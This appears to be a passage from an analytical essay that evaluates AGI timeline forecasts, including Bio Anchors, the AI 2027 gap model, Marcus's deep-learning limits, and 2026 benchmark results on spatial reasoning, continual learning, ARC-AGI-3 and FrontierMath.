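Davidson's model already accounts for funding in a rougher way. Besides counting years as attempts at AGI, he counted percentage increases in total researcher-years and in the compute behind the largest AI systems. His central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4% based on years, 8% based on researcher-years and 15% based on compute.

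The compute figure is the average of two probabilities, each based on a different assumption about spending. The chance was 11% if the largest training run in 2036 cost $100 million, and 20% if it cost $100 billion. Multiplying spending by a thousand therefore less than doubled the probability. One recent frontier run cost about $500 million in compute, which is already above the lower spending assumption.

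Davidson also tried versions in which AGI needs several separate achievements, either in parallel or in sequence. These made AGI much less likely in the first decades of research but gave similar results for 2036, because he didn't assume how many of the achievements researchers had already made by 2020. A list of named problems is an attempt to supply that number.

### Roadmaps in the chip industry

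Chip companies made detailed lists of unsolved problems for decades. From the late 1990s until 2016, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors set out what chips and manufacturing tools would have to do in each of roughly the next 15 years. Its tables gave numerical requirements, such as the size of a chip's smallest features, and used colors to show how close engineers were to meeting them. White meant a manufacturable solution existed, yellow meant engineers knew of one, and red meant nobody did. People in the industry called the point where a table turned mostly red the "red brick wall".

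The roadmap had explicit criteria and regular updates, but it didn't give a probability that engineers would turn a red cell yellow in time. Its dates were also partly plans, since toolmakers and chip designers used them to decide what to have ready and when. Publishing a date could therefore help the industry meet it. AI developers have no comparable shared plan, and it would be hard to write one for continual learning, which has no obvious equivalent of a feature size.

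### The gaps in AI 2027

Lifland and Jurkovic came closer to a full forecast with a method they called benchmarks-and-gaps. They began with RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, and estimated when AI would match roughly what the best human could do on each task in eight hours. They then listed the gaps that would remain between such a system and a superhuman coder.

The forecasters gave each gap a milestone harder than the last. To cross the first gap, AI must complete month-long software projects with 80% reliability, at human cost and speed, with clear instructions and automatic tests of its work. The second milestone is the same, except that the work is in codebases of more than 500,000 lines. For the third, AI no longer has the tests and gets only a vague description of the goal. No existing benchmark could check these milestones, though the forecasters thought people might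 build some.

For each gap, they estimated how many months it would take to cross at the 2024 pace of AI progress. Forecasters from a company called FutureSearch did the same. These are the median estimates:

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long projects | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without outside feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several linked projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
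| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Simple total | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Because AI has to pass the milestones in order, the simulation adds the times together instead of taking the latest date. It draws each time from a wide range, with a correlation of 0.7 between them, so if one gap turns out to be hard, the others probably will too. It then shortens the total to account for AI speeding up its own development. It also halves the growth of compute from 2029, on the assumption that investment can't keep growing as fast.

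The list makes it easy to see where the forecasters disagree. FutureSearch expected AI to handle month-long projects sooner than the other two did, but its estimate of how long AI would take to work without feedback was three to six times as long as theirs. The estimates rest on little evidence. To estimate the feedback gap, Lifland guessed how much AI relied on having its attempts scored, multiplied that by a guess about how much harder real work is, and reduced the result by a guess about how much help earlier milestones would give. The resulting range was 0.8 to 45 months.

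Jurkovic also relied on intuition, but he compared it with data. For METR tasks of under an hour, AI's best success rate on messier tasks in February 2025 was 15 months behind its success rate on tidier ones. For longer tasks, the lag was seven months. Measuring a lag like this is probably a better way to estimate the size of a gap, though it assumes that AI will keep improving on messy tasks as fast as on tidy ones.

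The results also depended heavily on the parts of the model unrelated to the list. Lifland's median moved from December 2028 in the original April 2025 version to March 2030 in an update dated that May. The largest cause was a better treatment of diminishing returns to software research. The forecasters later found a coding error that had exaggerated how much AI would speed up its own development and had shifted the median by about nine months.

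In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model with one that has no list of gaps. The new model extrapolates METR's time horizons and adjusts for compute, researchers and diminishing returns. With Lifland's median assumptions, its forecast for the superhuman coder was the end of 2031, three to five years later than the forecast from the simpler of the two earlier 2025 models. The forecasters attributed most of the change to better modeling of automated AI research, and less to new evidence about what AI could do.

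### Newman's indicators

Newman described the slowest and fastest paths to AGI that he found plausible, then looked for signs that would tell them apart. He didn't try to calculate a date. On the slow path, AI gets very good at tidy problems with clear answers but struggles with everything else, and still hasn't transformed the world by 2035. On the fast path, AGI might come soon after 2028, though he had trouble imagining it any earlier.

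His signs of the fast path include reasoning models that improve on questions without clear right answers, widespread use of AI agents for tasks lasting hours, and fewer silly mistakes. He also looks for continued rapid growth in data center spending, because that spending pays for progress and shows how confident the big companies are. If AGI was only a few years away, he expected major progress on many of these signs in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026.

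Some of these signs are much easier to check than others. Anyone can look up capital spending, but people could argue at length about whether a model "consistently wows" its users. To use the list, a forecaster would have to write precise criteria for the vaguer signs.

Newman also expected that AGI within three or four years would take at least one breakthrough a year as important as the first reasoning models. He counted only one in the roughly two years between GPT-4 and OpenAI's o3. If breakthroughs arrive at random at that average rate, the chance of three or more in the next three years is about 19%. If doubling research inputs raised the rate by about 41% (an elasticity of one half), the chance would rise to about 36%. Both figures depend on a rate estimated from a single breakthrough, so the true chance could easily be much higher or lower.

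## How forecasts based on spending and compute have done

People have forecast AI from computing power for decades, with mixed results. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted AGI in 2010, based on how many operations per second the human brain performs. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040, according to the AI Futures Project. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same approach around 2000 and predicted AGI in the late 2020s, which is still possible.

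The best-documented forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report, usually called Bio Anchors, which she wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Enough time has passed to compare its inputs with what happened.

### How Bio Anchors works

Cotra estimated when someone would build transformative AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, she meant AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which would probably require it to be about as smart as people. She projected how much effective compute a developer could afford in each future year, estimated how much would be needed to train such a system, and looked for the year when the first figure would reach the second.

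Cotra estimated how much compute would be affordable by multiplying forecasts of spending on the largest training run, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic progress. The amount needed was much more speculative, so she used several estimates from biology, which she called anchors. The most natural anchor starts with the computation that a human brain performs and estimates the compute needed to train a neural network that performs as much. The answer depends on how far ahead the system has to plan, so Cotra calculated it for horizons of seconds, weeks and years. Evolution eventually produced human brains, so a stranger anchor adds up the computation in all animal brains over the whole of evolution, over 90% of it in nematode worms.

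Cotra combined the anchors into one forecast, giving more weight to the more plausible ones. The median was about 2050, though some accounts give 2053. In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040.

Davidson revised the method in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, mainly by accounting for the research that AI systems could do before AGI. He estimates that AGI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value. If effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, developers would need about seven years to cross that gap. But AI would do a growing share of the research, so they would cross it faster. This speedup brought the median forecast forward from 2053 to 2043.

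### Where the forecast went wrong

In 2025 John Crox compared the inputs of Davidson's model with data and projections from Epoch AI. Scott Alexander used the comparison to grade Bio Anchors in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026).

Cotra and Davidson forecast spending and FLOP per dollar well, and Alexander credits them with more or less predicting the data center boom. They left out the growing length of training runs, which made their forecast of physical compute somewhat too low. Their big mistake was underestimating algorithmic progress, which they put at a factor of about 1.3 a year, while Epoch AI puts it at 3. As a result, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold.

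How much this matters depends on how far developers still have to go:

**years needed = orders of magnitude to cross / log₁₀(yearly growth)**

OpenAI trained GPT-3 with about 10²³ FLOP. Alexander estimates that AGI in Cotra's model is about twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten) beyond that, so it would need roughly 10³⁵ FLOP. The forecasters assumed that physical compute would grow about 2.8-fold a year, which is the expected 3.6 divided by 1.3.

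| Inputs | Physical compute | Algorithmic progress | Effective compute | Years to cross twelve orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As forecast | 2.8 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 21.6 |
| Only physical compute corrected | 3.6 | 1.3 | 4.7 | 17.9 |
| Only algorithmic progress corrected | 2.8 | 3 | 8.3 | 13.1 |
| Both corrected | 3.6 | 3 | 10.7 | 11.7 |

Correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress moves the forecast date 8.5 years earlier, while correcting only the estimate of physical compute moves it 3.7 years earlier. If a forecaster in 2020 had known exactly how much companies would spend, what chips would cost and how long training runs would last, her date would still have been six years later than the fully corrected one.

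Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the input she had studied least. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much compute developers needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 developers needed 44 times less, which is a halving about every 16 months, or a factor of 1.7 a year. Cotra suspected that researchers improve faster on a narrow task with a clear benchmark than they would on transformative AI, so she lowered the rate to a factor of 1.3 a year, or a halving about every 32 months.

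Alexander thinks the adjustment should have been in the opposite direction. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between tasks and is slower on easy ones, where researchers have already found the obvious improvements. Still, the adjustment caused less of the error than the data did. If Cotra had used 1.7 unchanged, crossing twelve orders of magnitude would have taken about 18 years, which is still far too long.

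Crox's write-up shows that he did more than put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, which is how Alexander explains its 2030 date for AGI. Updating only the growth rates moved the model's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also cut the effective compute that AGI needs from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³², because he judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. Davidson's model assumes a fixed distance between automating the first 1% of tasks and automating all of them, so a forecaster's judgment of what current systems can do also determines the model's compute requirement for AGI.

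With both changes, the model's forecast was late 2028. Crox arrived at about 2030 after considering faster and slower scenarios. He calls the second change more debatable. About half of the correction comes from better data about growth, and the rest from a new guess about the requirement, which nobody can check yet.

Cotra's spending forecast has been fairly accurate so far. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, about twice the $500 million estimated for one frontier run. She assumed spending would then double only every two years until it reached 1% of GDP. If investment in the largest run keeps tripling every year, her forecast will soon be too low as well.

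### A date that nobody can score

Nobody can check the date Cotra forecast, because AGI has no agreed arrival date. Alexander calls it twenty years too late, but he is comparing it with what forecasters believed in 2026, and they could be wrong too. If AGI arrives in 2050, Cotra will have predicted the date correctly despite using the wrong growth rates.

The growth rates support arguments on both sides. People who rely on spending data can point out that Cotra forecast spending fairly well five years ahead, in an industry that was changing very fast. The errors in Bio Anchors also made its AGI forecast later than it would have been with corrected inputs, although critics usually accuse them of expecting AGI too soon. Bouchard and others who doubt the value of funding data can answer that spending was easier to forecast than the most important input, which was how quickly researchers would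 find better methods. Cotra could not have learned that from budgets.

But the miss isn't evidence for forecasting from lists of named problems either. Algorithmic progress is an average over many improvements, and a forecaster in 2020 could have estimated it better by measuring it on language models, without naming any unsolved problems. Many of those improvements also came from expensive experiments.

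The same arithmetic shows roughly how a spending freeze would affect the forecast. Six years of 10.7-fold annual growth covers 6.2 of the twelve orders of magnitude, leaving 5.8 after 2026, which would take another 5.7 years at the same rate. If spending froze permanently and better chips and methods alone kept effective compute growing 4.2-fold a year, the remaining wait would be 9.3 years. A two-year freeze would cause a delay of less than a year.

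Alexander guessed in the comments on his Astral Codex Ten post that a collapse in investment would delay AI progress by a year or two. He thought Google would probably buy its rivals' data centers cheaply and hire their researchers. Another commenter doubted that companies would keep investing in new chip factories after a crash. Without that investment, the amount of compute added each year would stop growing. The estimate of less than a year also doesn't account for the better methods that developers would fail to find because they ran fewer experiments.

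### The critics, six years later

The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that Bio Anchors was mostly an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's Law would continue. Under Moore's Law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which makes computing cheaper. If computing keeps getting cheaper, developers can eventually afford any amount of it, even enough to simulate evolution. This objection has mattered less than he expected, because most of the recent growth in training compute has come from increased spending.

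His more general point, that a complicated model can depend on one or two numbers its author has barely examined, looks much better. He mentioned algorithmic progress almost in passing as an example, since Cotra's estimate of it relied on one paper about image classifiers.

Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organization Apollo Research explained that Cotra could have used ranges instead of single values for inputs such as algorithmic efficiency. Her forecast would then have been more uncertain and would have put more probability on early dates. Instead, she gave less than a 10% chance to AGI arriving as soon as the median forecaster now expects.

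A forecast made today would still need to give a range. Bengio and colleagues put algorithmic progress at 2- to 6-fold a year. Combined with 3.6-fold annual growth in physical compute, that means effective compute would take 9 to 14 years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude.

Some newer estimates fall outside that range. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) notes that the standard figure of 3 comes from data for 2012 to 2023 and covers only pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. It finds a factor of 16 to 60 for models released between 2023 and 2025 when later training stages are included. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds a factor of only about 1.6 when the amount of data and model size stay fixed.

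These studies measure different things. Catching up with an existing model may be much easier than building the first one of its kind, and holding data and size fixed excludes some of the ways researchers improve efficiency. But the calculation gives nearly 16 years with an input of 1.6 and less than seven with an input of 16. Six years after Bio Anchors, the input that contributed most to its error is still the hardest to measure.

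Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole method because he didn't trust the anchors and expected some new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. He also argued that the date should be earlier, because either deep learning would succeed quickly or people would invent something better long before the 2050s.

Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect AGI sooner but wrong about why, because no new paradigm has appeared. The main surprise since 2020 was how much models improved when developers let them reason longer before answering. Alexander considers this interesting but too small to count as a new paradigm.

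A critic who replied to Alexander thought long reasoning was exactly the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, because it let GPT-5 improve on GPT-4 without the usual hundredfold increase in training compute. Another participant defended Cotra, arguing that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so developers can't keep scaling it as they scaled training.

Part of this disagreement is about how to classify new methods, because even a revolutionary method counts as algorithmic progress if it saves training compute. A defender of Bio Anchors can therefore count reasoning models as a temporary rise in the algorithmic factor and say that the paradigm never changed. That reasonably describes the past, but it wouldn't have helped anyone in 2020 predict reasoning models.

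The critic also objected to the anchors. Alexander argues that the strange ones hardly matter because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, leaving an estimate close to that of the most plausible anchor, a system with the computing capacity of a human brain that plans hours or days ahead. The critic answered that if a procedure produces an estimate that depends on how much worms compute, people should also doubt its sensible-looking estimates. This is a good reason to distrust Cotra's estimate of the compute AGI requires, but it doesn't explain the error in the growth rates, which didn't depend on the anchors.

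One commenter at Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had determined Cotra's forecast in advance. The commenter argued that if she had assumed faster algorithmic progress, she might have changed something else to keep the date socially acceptable. Alexander doubted this because she had only one suitable study to work from. The commenter replied that she had plenty of other inputs to adjust, since her 2022 update made about five changes that shortened her timelines, and none was simply a higher rate of algorithmic progress. Outsiders can't determine who is right, but forecasters can reduce the risk of this bias by choosing their inputs before they see the resulting date.

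### Forecasts from compute in 2026

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* extends current trends to 2030 and projects training runs of around 10²⁹ FLOP and investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. It then uses benchmark trends, rather than a guess at how much compute AGI needs, to estimate what AI could do by then in software, mathematics, biology and weather forecasting.

The estimate of about 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 follows from the recent trend, since growing 4.6-fold a year for five years would multiply the 10²⁶ FLOP of 2025's largest runs by about 2,000. On Cotra's scale, ten years of algorithmic progress at a factor of 3 a year would make that compute equivalent to about 6 × 10³³ FLOP with 2020 methods. This is about one-seventeenth of 10³⁵ FLOP, and closing the gap would take a little over a year at the corrected growth rate.

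Other forecasters have turned to direct measures of what AI can do. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted how AI would progress that year. About a month later, she wrote in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that her forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative".

The AI Futures Project combines such measures with effective compute to forecast when the automated coder will arrive. It defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), project leader Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of METR's new time horizon measurements.

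This model has a weakness similar to the one in Bio Anchors. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the forecast date for the automated coder could move from 2028 to 2049 depending on one number, which describes whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier or harder than the last. METR's analysis expresses doubt that anyone can measure time horizons well enough to settle that number, and suggests looking at how much AI speeds up people's work.

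### Revenue and uplift as anchors

In its second-quarter update for 2026, the AI Futures Project added two ways to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder requires. It still uses time horizons, but its forecasters had found that nobody knew what horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The new methods use coding uplift, which is how much faster engineers work with AI, and the revenue of the leading AI developer. Each forecaster decides how much weight to give the three methods, and uplift gets the most.

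Revenue isn't a funding level, because it comes from customers and not from investors or capital budgets. A company can raise billions on a promise, but customers mostly pay for AI they can already use. The forecasters found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index:

**future revenue = current revenue × 10^(gain in index points / 15)**

They guess what the leading company's revenue would be when it had just built an automated coder, then work out how many more points that requires. If the answer were ten times current revenue, the index would have to rise by 15 points, which takes about a year at the present pace. A hundredfold increase would take two years. (Both multiples are only illustrations.)

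The forecasters don't expect revenue to keep growing that fast. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but their median estimate of the current rate is five- to sevenfold. At sixfold growth, the two waits become 15 months and two and a half years. Revenue also depends on how much compute a company reserves for customers and how much profit it makes on each sale, so revenue can rise without improvement in the models.

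It is also unclear how much revenue would show that coding had been automated. In a LessWrong comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, one participant suggested watching for the point when revenue from AI coding seemed likely to exceed the combined income of all software engineers. But an automated coder might replace most engineers for far less than their salaries.

The simplest extrapolation of uplift assumes that the speedup minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes engineers twice as fast, that this excess doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speedup. Growth from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months. Counting from summer 2026, the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

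The starting point is very uncertain. Kokotajlo treats an uplift of 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, and METR thought its results were probably too low. Starting from 1.04, the same calculation gives 44 months. In April 2026 Anthropic's employees reported an average speedup of 4, which would reduce that to 13 months, but the forecasters suspect the employees overestimated the speedup.

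The three methods gave quite similar dates for the automated coder, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. This agreement is weaker support than three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and all three use the same projection of effective compute. The forecasters admit that they might have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views, though they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing the inputs. Eli Lifland, however, saw the results of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift inputs.

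The AI 2027 forecasters compared events with their scenario and found progress running at about 70–90% of the speed they had described. At 75% of that speed, the scenario's automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028.

Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, thought the model was overconfident. He lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. All the forecasts assume that AI companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so a late automated coder would not prove the forecasts wrong if governments or the companies themselves had slowed development.

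## How lists of unsolved problems have held up

A list of unsolved problems fails as a forecast if researchers solve the problems much sooner than the writer expected, or if they solve all of them and still don't have AGI. The 2025 lists are only about a year old, so an older list gives a longer test.

### Marcus's ten limits of deep learning

In *Deep Learning* (2018), Gary Marcus, then a psychologist at New York University, described ten limits of deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. He gave no dates. He argued that deep learning would need other techniques to reach AGI. MIT Technology Review's *The Case Against Deep-Learning Hype* (2018) was inclined to agree that deep learning could not solve everything.

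Marcus thought many of the limits arose because neural networks can fill the gaps between their training examples but can't go beyond them. He concluded this from a 1997 experiment in which he trained small networks to repeat whatever number they received, but showed them only even numbers, written in binary. The networks could repeat some even numbers they had never seen, but they failed on every odd one. Given 15, for example, a network answered 14. Even numbers always end in 0 in binary, so the networks had never had to copy a final 1. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM, 2025), he still considered the inability to go beyond training examples the most important weakness of language models.

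The table gives one reasonable grading of the ten limits. "Solved" means that AI now does about as well as people on the kind of task Marcus described, and "reduced" means that AI has clearly improved but still does worse than people.

| Limit in 2018 | State in 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Needs too much data | Open | Training still takes trillions of words |
| Transfers poorly to new situations | Reduced | Large gains on unfamiliar puzzles and games |
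| Has no natural way to handle hierarchy | Reduced | Handles complex sentences, but planning is in dispute |
| Struggles with open-ended inference | Solved for text | Reads about as well as educated people |
| Is opaque | Open | Developers still can't fully explain a model's decisions |
| Makes little use of prior knowledge | Reduced | Answers common-sense questions and can use other software |
| Can't tell causation from correlation | Reduced | Explains causes in words, but judges physical events poorly |
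| Assumes a stable world | Open | Models stop learning after training, though they can look things up |
| Gives answers that people can't fully trust | Open | Models still state falsehoods with confidence |
| Is hard to engineer with | Open | Nobody can guarantee how a model will behave in new conditions |

Ordinary chatbots can now easily answer some of Marcus's test questions, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. In 2018 he knew of nobody who had even tried to answer such questions with deep learning. The questions have been online for years, so a model may have seen them in training. But GPT-5 also got full marks for reading and writing in the much broader tests that Hendrycks and colleagues used.

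Progress on the need for data is harder to judge. Marcus invented the word "schmister", meaning a sister between the ages of 10 and 21, to show that people can learn a concept from a single definition. A chatbot can now do this within a conversation. Steve Newman, in Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (2025), suspects that examples in a conversation only bring up ideas the model already learned in training. He also notes that a teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars had logged millions of hours and were still being prepared for highways and snow.

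Most of the limits that have eased involve what a model can do with a given question, while most of those that remain involve how developers build it. Anyone who had expected all ten to hold back useful AI would have predicted far less progress than there was. Marcus feared that disappointed investors would bring on another AI winter, a collapse in funding like that of the 1970s.

In *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*, Marcus (2024) later graded a 2022 article of his own that made similar criticisms. He marked nearly every claim "still true" and judged the article "right on the money". One claim was that machines were a long way from genuinely understanding language, but he offered no test for this. He accepted that scaling had "undeniably helped" but said it had solved none of the problems he raised.

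Marcus also disputes how much credit scaling deserves for recent progress. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he attributes the strength of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to the conventional software around the language model, which includes a set of fixed if-then rules with 486 branch points. He calls this combination neurosymbolic AI. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he describes a hybrid planning system that was nearly 100 times as energy-efficient as a language model, but adds that the approach is "not a panacea", since researchers built the system for one purpose.

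If Marcus is right, people who credit general scaling with easing the limits he listed are wrong about the cause. Researchers could check this by comparing different models with the same surrounding software, then one model with different software. ARC-AGI-3, a 2026 test that uses unfamiliar games, has produced results for both kinds of comparison.

### The 2025 lists a year later

Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close the gaps in visual and spatial ability. In MindCube, one of their tests, a model gets a few photographs of a scene and has to work out where things are, including hidden objects, or how the scene would look after a move. People score about 95% on a sample of the questions, according to Epoch AI.

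GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 scored 59.7%. For Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro, *Spatial-TTT* (2026) reports 63.9% on a smaller version of the test, while *World2Mind* (2026) reports 75.1%. Gemini 3 Pro closed about 12% of the gap between GPT-5 and people by the first figure and about 44% by the second. A forecaster extending the trend would get very different dates from these two measurements, which were published in the same month.

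Methods aimed at the problem did better. Spatial-TTT, a model designed for spatial tasks, scored 76.2%. Gemini 3 Pro reached 81.6% with a toolkit that supplies map-like information about the scene. *SpatialMind* (2026) still used MindCube to compare methods in November 2026.

Newer tests reveal other spatial weaknesses. *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 61% and people scored 88%, with the widest gap on questions about perspective. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 50% on a task where the best earlier model scored 36% and people score about 79%. *PolyComp* (2026) tests reasoning about shapes made of joined cubes. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 50%, at a cost of almost a dollar per answer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 27.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

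General progress has helped with spatial reasoning, but unevenly. On 500 questions in *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026), OpenAI's models improved from 53.6% for GPT-4o to 65.8% for GPT-5 and 71.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Yet the older Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%, about level with Astra given the number of questions, and the small model HoliWorld-VL-4B beat GPT-5 overall. No model got more than 34% of the distance questions right.

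Progress on Khoja and Hiscott's other two visual measures is unclear, because neither has a series of newer results comparable to MindCube's. These are SPACE, a spatial reasoning test on which GPT-5 scored 70.8%, and IntPhys 2, which tests whether a model can tell if events in a video are physically possible. Gains on MindCube are poor evidence of progress on IntPhys 2, because a model can track where objects are without understanding how they fall or collide.

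Progress on hallucinations is hard to track because the tests keep changing. Khoja and Hiscott used SimpleQA. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes a newer test, AA-Omniscience, which adds points for correct answers, subtracts them for wrong ones and gives none for declining to answer. A model that gets 45% right and 55% wrong would score −10, while one that gets 40% right and declines the rest would score 40. This scoring discourages guessing, but forecasters can't use the scores to extend the SimpleQA trend directly.

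Reliability seems to improve more slowly than ability. Princeton's *Safety on GAIA* leaderboard rates AI agents for both accuracy and reliability. One agent with 20% accuracy scores 0.76 for reliability, and another with almost 75% accuracy scores 0.80. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the figures support treating reliability as a separate problem. VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts* suggests that the problem still matters in practical work.

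AISI's indicator for long tasks has moved fastest. The success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from below 5% to over 40% in two years, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI extrapolated METR's seven-month doubling in task length and projected that AI would complete month-long tasks by 2030. Applying the same doubling time to METR's 2026 measurements moves that date to 2028.

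The evidence on AISI's other indicators is less clear. The best evidence of original insight comes from mathematics, where AI has produced new proofs, including some for problems that Paul Erdős left open. AISI also wanted to see progress on work that is hard to check, such as AI winning essay prizes with human judges. Artificial Analysis, the company behind AA-Omniscience, now ranks AI-written documents and spreadsheets, but it uses Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, so its rankings are weaker evidence than a win before human judges.

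### Continual learning

Continual learning is still unsolved. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (September 2026) declared that GPT-6 Astra met the firm's own definition of AGI, but said that current models do not adapt to a user's preferences over months or build shared context as a colleague would.

Some products do have a kind of memory. ChatGPT can save notes about a user and read them in later conversations. Other systems search a collection of documents and put the relevant passages into the model's context window. Neither method changes the model's parameters, so the model can recall a correction without getting better at the job.

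In *Continual Learning*, Henning distinguishes storing experiences from learning from them. A home robot needs memory to know which plants it watered last week and continual learning to get better at keeping them alive. Good notes might be enough to pass the memory tests behind Khoja's forecast, since many of them measure recall.

AISI suggested watching techniques such as Self-Adapting Language Models, in which a model writes its own training material and then learns from it. Spatial-TTT uses a related idea, test-time training, in which a model adjusts some of its parameters while it processes a video. Its MindCube score suggests that this helps it understand scenes, but does not show that it would remember months of work.

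Akimov (2026) noted in February on a personal blog, *AGI Progress Journal*, that xAI had launched a test version of Grok 4.2 with "rapid learning" and weekly improvement cycles, but no benchmark results. Weekly updates could make a model more current, but if xAI does the retraining and gives every customer the same new version, the model is not learning each customer's job.

Newman gives several reasons why the problem is difficult. Developers train models on tens of trillions of tokens, but a system that learns on the job must learn from the far fewer examples that one project provides. Larger context windows might help, but they are expensive, and Newman doubts that they will be enough for large projects. Developers might also want to combine what many copies learned in different jobs. But the changes that made one copy a good accountant might interfere with those that made another a good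 therapist, and both would have learned private details about clients.

None of these results would meet a criterion such as matching a person after three months in an unfamiliar office job, because none of them measure performance over anything like that period.

Continual learning has no measurable trend to extrapolate, and Henning thinks it is impossible to forecast AGI until it has one. But a forecaster can still give a probability with a wide range. Forecasters can also infer little from a score near zero about how long it will stay there.

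### Hard tests that fell quickly

François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests check whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from very little information. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 did well on a reasoning test that Yoshua Bengio said "many experts, including myself, thought was out of reach until recently" (quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *Final report of the IPCC of AI*). In October 2025 Khoja and Hiscott still put AI below human level on ARC-AGI. They thought poor vision was the main cause, because models did much worse when a puzzle was enlarged without changing its logic. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, has since verified a score of 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first version of the tests.

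ARC-AGI-3 uses interactive environments, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize's announcements show how quickly AI caught up in 2026:

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, harness with OpenAI's features | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and manages the information the model receives and retains. ARC Prize published both of Astra's scores on the same day, so the 37-point difference came from the harness. The higher-scoring version used context-management features that OpenAI designed.

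These results partly support Marcus's view that the software around a model can matter a great deal. But ARC Prize treats the standard-harness score as the like-for-like figure, and the best comparable score rose by about 62 points in six months. That gain must have come mostly from better models. The second harness's features also differ from the if-then rules Marcus credits in Claude Code, because they managed context.

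Forecasters need to include the harness in the resolution criterion. Someone who predicted in March that AI would pass 95% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year could claim to be right on one harness but not the other. Astra's scores also show that performance on one hard test may be a poor guide to performance on another. Astra got nearly everything right on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's features, but no more than 28% of the distance questions in *Ropedia Xperience 2*.

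AI models solved FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, almost as fast. The best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems in July 2025. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI corrected errors across FrontierMath in June 2026 and cut Tier 4 to 43 problems, but the correction can't explain most of such a large rise.

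A high score also may not show how a model found the answers. Newman observed in 2025 that AI often solved FrontierMath problems with an obscure theorem or a long calculation rather than an elegant approach. A forecaster who used the benchmark to measure mathematical insight might therefore overestimate AI's progress.

Some hard tests start with low scores because their designers choose questions that current models get wrong. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, excluded any question that a leading model could already answer, according to the University of Sydney (2026). When it was released in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8%. Models can fail some questions partly by bad luck, so a new model may do better on such a test even if it is no more capable overall.

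### What changed each problem

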